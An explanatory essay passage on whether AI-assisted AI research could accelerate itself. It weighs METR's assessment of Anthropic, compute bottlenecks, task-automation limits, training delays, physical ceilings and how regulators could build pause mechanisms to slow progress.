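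The weakest input is the estimate of how much AI helps. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day as before, and warned that this figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, concludes from the same figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation, which some of his colleagues disagree with, assumes that the code is as good and concise as before.

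The writer Ramez Naam was much more sceptical in September 2026, when he estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger. The gap between his figure and 1.6 must come from one or more of the three factors in the condition. His later post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), suggests that much of the gap comes from the help AI gives to research. It compares the length of the tasks that AI completes with 80% success inside companies with the length that benchmark scores would predict. The predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If benchmarks overstate AI's abilities that much, a one-point gain on a capability index helps research much less than it appears to.

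That objection only partly applies to the 9%, which comes from engineers' experience at work rather than from predicted task lengths. But people can misjudge how much a tool helps them, and a modest overestimate would widen the gap considerably.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence so far on actual acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the design and the figures. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR researchers worked inside Anthropic, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

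Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, and another is that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

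METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described early signs of such contributions.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect information that could speed up its competitors. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the redacted material, which are close to what one would need to calculate the strength of the loop. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz,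 2026) reports METR's conclusion that no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration have appeared. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

### Why faster progress may not sustain itself

Even if AI doubled the pace of progress, that wouldn't show that the reinforcing loop can accelerate progress by itself. Suppose AI gives research effort a single lasting boost, just large enough to double g, and then gets no better at research while human effort keeps growing at its old rate. Researchers would use up ideas twice as fast, and the balancing loop would start to lower g. With β at 1.01 and a normal doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace would be only 1.24 times normal after six months and 1.08 times normal after a year.

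Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold progress at its new pace, because human labour is growing at more or less its old rate. She also explains why that contribution must already be much larger than a factor of two. Capability comes from training compute as well as better software, so doubling overall progress requires software progress that is two to three times as fast. Software progress in turn depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the boost to labour has to be the square of that speedup, or about four to nine times. After allowing for the ideas already used up, Cotra estimates a boost of roughly ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic staff informally report.

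If these figures are right, AI's help has been growing quickly, but Anthropic was also adding people and hardware during that time. Self-sustaining acceleration means progress would still speed up if those inputs stopped growing, and nobody has observed that situation.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that extra computing power for experiments accounts for more of the acceleration. This is separate from the training compute that METR excluded as a cause. A company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy more capacity to test their ideas. Tadepalli's model gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power for research a weight of 0.45. If both grew in proportion, METR's 80% would fall to 44%, in line with his conclusion that AI's share is below half. This result depends heavily on how much capacity Anthropic actually added,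 which can't be determined from its incentives.

A rival explanation involves no feedback from AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index also began rising about twice as fast in 2024. The cause was reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores sped up only once, in late 2025, so this could be the same improvement arriving later. This explanation fits the public scores well. If it is right, progress moved from one steady pace to a faster one, and there is no reason to expect another increase in pace. METR's private evidence may count against this explanation, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

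Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's estimates at face value and calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of this by November 2026 below 4%. They infer that each point on the index now multiplies AI's help to research by more than the previous point did. If so, the 9% return from Cunningham and colleagues would be too low for current models, because it is an average over the period since coding agents appeared. We still would not know how far above 9% the return now is, and the difference between 10% and 16% determines whether the loop sustains itself.

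Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, because AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He has moved only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards. He now sees a much stronger link from more capable AI to more research labour, but only a slightly stronger link from more labour to more total effort, because doubling the pace without a shortage of computing power for experiments does not rule out a shortage later.

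## Bottlenecks, delays and outside resistance

A shortage of computing power would slow AI research by weakening the reinforcing loop, because each gain in AI capability would bring less extra research. Diminishing returns could then dominate without having become any stronger. The shortage isn't itself a balancing loop, because the stock of chips is fixed and progress in software doesn't use it up the way an epidemic uses up susceptible people.

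Other proposed brakes on takeoff also differ from a thermostat. A long training run delays the reinforcing loop. A physical limit on software creates a balancing loop, but nobody chose its goal. Someone compares the actual state of affairs with an acceptable one, and acts to reduce the difference, only when the public or a government reacts to AI progress.

### Whether research labour can replace computing power

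Better AI gives a laboratory more research labour, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Whether labour can make up for scarce computing power depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much companies shift between inputs when relative prices change. If the elasticity is 2 and wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, companies raise their ratio of computing power to staff by about 2%. The inputs are substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At zero, research needs them in fixed proportions.

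Suppose research labour and chips have equal weight as inputs, and a laboratory multiplies its research labour by 100 without buying any more chips. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, the standard formula gives 30 times the research effort, and more labour would raise it further. If the elasticity is 0.5, effort rises to 1.98 times its original level, and no amount of labour could more than double it.

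Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates when r exceeds 1, as before. If it is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as they accumulate, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If ideas did get easier to find, even a fixed human staff could set off an explosion.

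The estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over that time, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it. This suggests that computing power can replace researchers, and the estimate is 2.58.

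Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages. The same shift in spending would then mean that companies paid more for experiments because they couldn't do without them. The estimate falls to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

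Both estimates are weak. Companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This especially weakens the second estimate, because it makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, though different definitions may explain some of the difference. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio was constant, but could invalidate the result if it changed over the decade. If the first estimate came from the right model, adding the size of training runs to the regression should have left it unchanged, but it dropped from 2.58 to below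 zero.

How well small experiments predict results at full scale would decide between them. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest ones. AI might also improve the extrapolation. If a laboratory learned to get the same information from experiments a tenth of the size, it could run ten times as many on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's model holds this skill constant. More efficient training algorithms wouldn't help in the same way, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full-scale runs by the same proportion.

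*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think that scale matters. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed individual innovations from a small model, they could account for less than a factor of ten. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one, and they extrapolate a gain of about 350-fold at the scale of 2023. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the gains they can reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale.

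The extrapolation is long, since the largest models tested had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers). If it holds, a laboratory short of computing power would struggle both to find the best ideas and to use them, because a major advance can look unremarkable in a small test. But a leading laboratory that stopped buying chips could still test ideas at today's scale, and would lose only the gains that appear at larger scales. According to Fortune (2026), the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI was still rising in 2026, and in mid-August reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025, though this count doesn't measure the size of the experiments.

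### Tasks that AI cannot do

Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks at almost no cost. The human researchers can all move to the remaining 10%, where each task now gets ten times as much human labour. If every task is essential in fixed proportions, research becomes ten times faster and no more, which is Amdahl's law again. If doing more of the automated tasks can partly make up for the others, the limit is higher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the general formula:

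maximum research capacity = L(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − s))

L is the capacity of the human staff alone, a is the automated share of tasks and s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which he takes to be below 1. The table gives the maximum as a multiple of L. Its last column uses Tadepalli's central value of s, which comes from an earlier model of AI and economic growth.

| Share of tasks automated | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.61 |
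|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 130,000 |

A laboratory would need unlimited automated labour to reach these figures. With 90% of tasks automated and s at 0.5, AI labour equivalent to 100 times the human staff gives 55 times the original capacity, and 1,000 times the staff gives 93. The limit on capacity rises tenfold or more each time the share of tasks not yet automated falls by a factor of ten, so these tasks are a severe bottleneck only if their share stops shrinking. A share fixed at 10% would eventually stop any acceleration.

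Tadepalli finds that acceleration can sustain itself only if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough and the computing power it needs also falls fast enough for a fixed stock of chips to supply more labour. He estimates the speed of automation from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days, and he calculates that each doubling of task length automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After excluding gains due to more computing power, he finds that each doubling of cumulative research raises the limit that human work places on research about 11-fold, when twofold would be enough.

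The efficiency of running AI rises about 2.1-fold, barely above the required twofold increase. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, but he doesn't treat this figure as a probability, because the inputs are so uncertain. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations. The model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments, so its results can't rule out the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied.

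His result on automation depends on task length being a good guide to what AI can do, and evidence from OpenAI casts some doubt on that. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. But success depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Length alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. People may still be doing some short tasks years after AI has mastered much longer ones.

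More than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents between four and eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Fortune, and people still set the research priorities. If choosing what to work on is the last task left to automate, it could take a small share of the hours and still hold back the rest of the work.

Uneven ability can also produce a temporary acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each use half the computation needed to build a model, and AI helps to improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total computation to 55% of its original level, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Making it 100 times as efficient raises the overall gain to only 1.98-fold. Progress speeds up at first and then stalls until AI can help with the other process. A low limit on improvement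 has the same effect. For example, software that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can improve only twofold.

They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as in making models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic could therefore be the start of a lasting acceleration or part of a temporary spurt. The overall pace looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require knowing which parts of the research AI is speeding up.

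### How a delay limits a reinforcing loop

A delay can make a balancing loop overshoot and oscillate, as it did for Meadows's car dealer. In a simple reinforcing loop, a delay only slows growth, however long it is. For example, if capability would double every three months without a delay, a three-month delay would stretch the doubling time to about 4.7 months.

A minimum delay does rule out growth to infinity in finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord treats self-improvement as a series of rounds, each of which takes some time to produce a better system. If each round lasts at least a day, only a finite number fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount, so the total gain is finite. Capability can become infinite in a limited time only if the rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into it. Rounds that halve in length each time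 do so, like the doublings of eight years, four, two and so on that pass Christiano's test. Rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so capability never becomes infinite.

The size of the gain in each round hardly affects whether growth reaches infinity in a limited time. Adding the same small amount each round is enough if infinitely many rounds fit into that time, but even a thousandfold gain per round is not enough if every round takes three months.

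Training runs currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Laboratories can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a finished model, and more efficient training would shorten the runs. Ord points out that the software around a model, which gives it tools and instructions, can change in seconds, while a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. He doubts that the fastest loops could produce much progress on their own, because they leave the model unchanged.

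Ord expects growth to accelerate while the rounds get shorter and then settle at a fast exponential rate, if each round takes some minimum time and multiplies capability by a fixed factor. That growth would be less steep than a vertical line on a graph, but four rounds in a year that each triple capability would still multiply it by 81.

### Physical ceilings

A physical ceiling creates a balancing loop like the one that ends an epidemic. Ord's simplest version follows the same logistic equation. If the ceiling is 1,000 times today's level, the balancing loop becomes dominant at 500 times today's level, after almost nine doublings.

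Progress could level off before AI reaches the limits of intelligence. Ord suggests the ceiling could be the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or a lack of information about a subject in the training data. Chan and colleagues report a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly got around this shortage by having models generate attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. In biology, checking an attempt may require a slow laboratory experiment, so AI could keep improving at AI research while its other abilities level off.

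### How revenue relieves bottlenecks

Holding hardware fixed isolates the software loop, but companies use their revenue from AI to buy chips. The added computing power makes AI more capable, which brings in more revenue and creates another reinforcing loop. Cunningham and colleagues describe this loop with a framework by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), who study feedback between AI, research and the wider economy.

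The strengths of the loops roughly add up, and progress accelerates if their total exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the software loop has a strength of about 0.6, so loops through revenue and investment would have to add more than about 0.4. A strong enough investment loop could accelerate progress even if algorithms did not improve. Neither case would be self-sustaining acceleration in the strict sense, because hardware would be growing.

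Investment takes effect more slowly than software improvements because factories and data centres take years to build. New chips also relieve the shortage of experiments only if companies use them for experiments. If companies double both their research hardware and the size of their largest training runs, they can run the same number of near-full-scale experiments as before. Buying chips would then make the models larger without easing the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second version.

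### Public opposition and regulation

Local opposition can turn data-centre construction into a balancing loop, in which more building leads residents to object and officials to refuse later projects, slowing the growth of computing power. But residents respond to noise, land use or electricity prices rather than to what AI can do. A laboratory could double the quality of its software on existing chips without making any of these worse. Local opposition therefore weakens the investment loop but has little effect on the software loop, except where better algorithms depend on greater scale.

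A government could build a balancing loop that responds directly to AI progress. It would need a measurement, an acceptable level and the power to correct deviations, and Chan and colleagues propose all three. Companies would report how much of their research AI does and how quickly their algorithms improve, and outside auditors, perhaps working inside the companies, would check the systems. The acceptable level could be a limit on how far capabilities may rise within a given period, or a set of safety measures that a company must have in place before it continues. Governments would also prepare ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres if a correction were needed.

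A limit on progress per period restricts how fast capability grows, not the level it can eventually reach. A regulator can enforce such a limit without predicting an explosion, which is useful because Ord shows that nobody can confirm or exclude one from measurements over a limited range without strong assumptions about what happens outside it. The regulator still has to measure the pace of progress, though, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. A regulator relying on faulty measurements can hold progress at the wrong pace indefinitely.

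Speed is the other difficulty. Suppose a regulator needs six months to collect data, reach a decision and enforce it. In Chan and colleagues' example of accelerating progress, with r at 1.39, software quality rises 2.7-fold in the first six months and more than tenfold between months 9 and 15. A regulator who kept pace at the start could therefore fall far behind within a year.

Deliberation would take up most of those six months, since stopping a workload in a data centre can be quick. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare their responses in advance and activate them as evidence arrives. A rule that triggers a pause at an agreed threshold could act much faster than a new law. It would also be easier to abuse or design badly, and they warn that a government could use such powers to slow every company except a favoured one. Competition between countries weakens the correction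 further unless each can verify that the others are complying.

Ord proposes that leading laboratories report how long each round of improvement takes, which a regulator would need to know to choose a response time. A regulator who can act within a month could step in between three-month training runs, but not between improvements that a laboratory makes to a finished model every few days.
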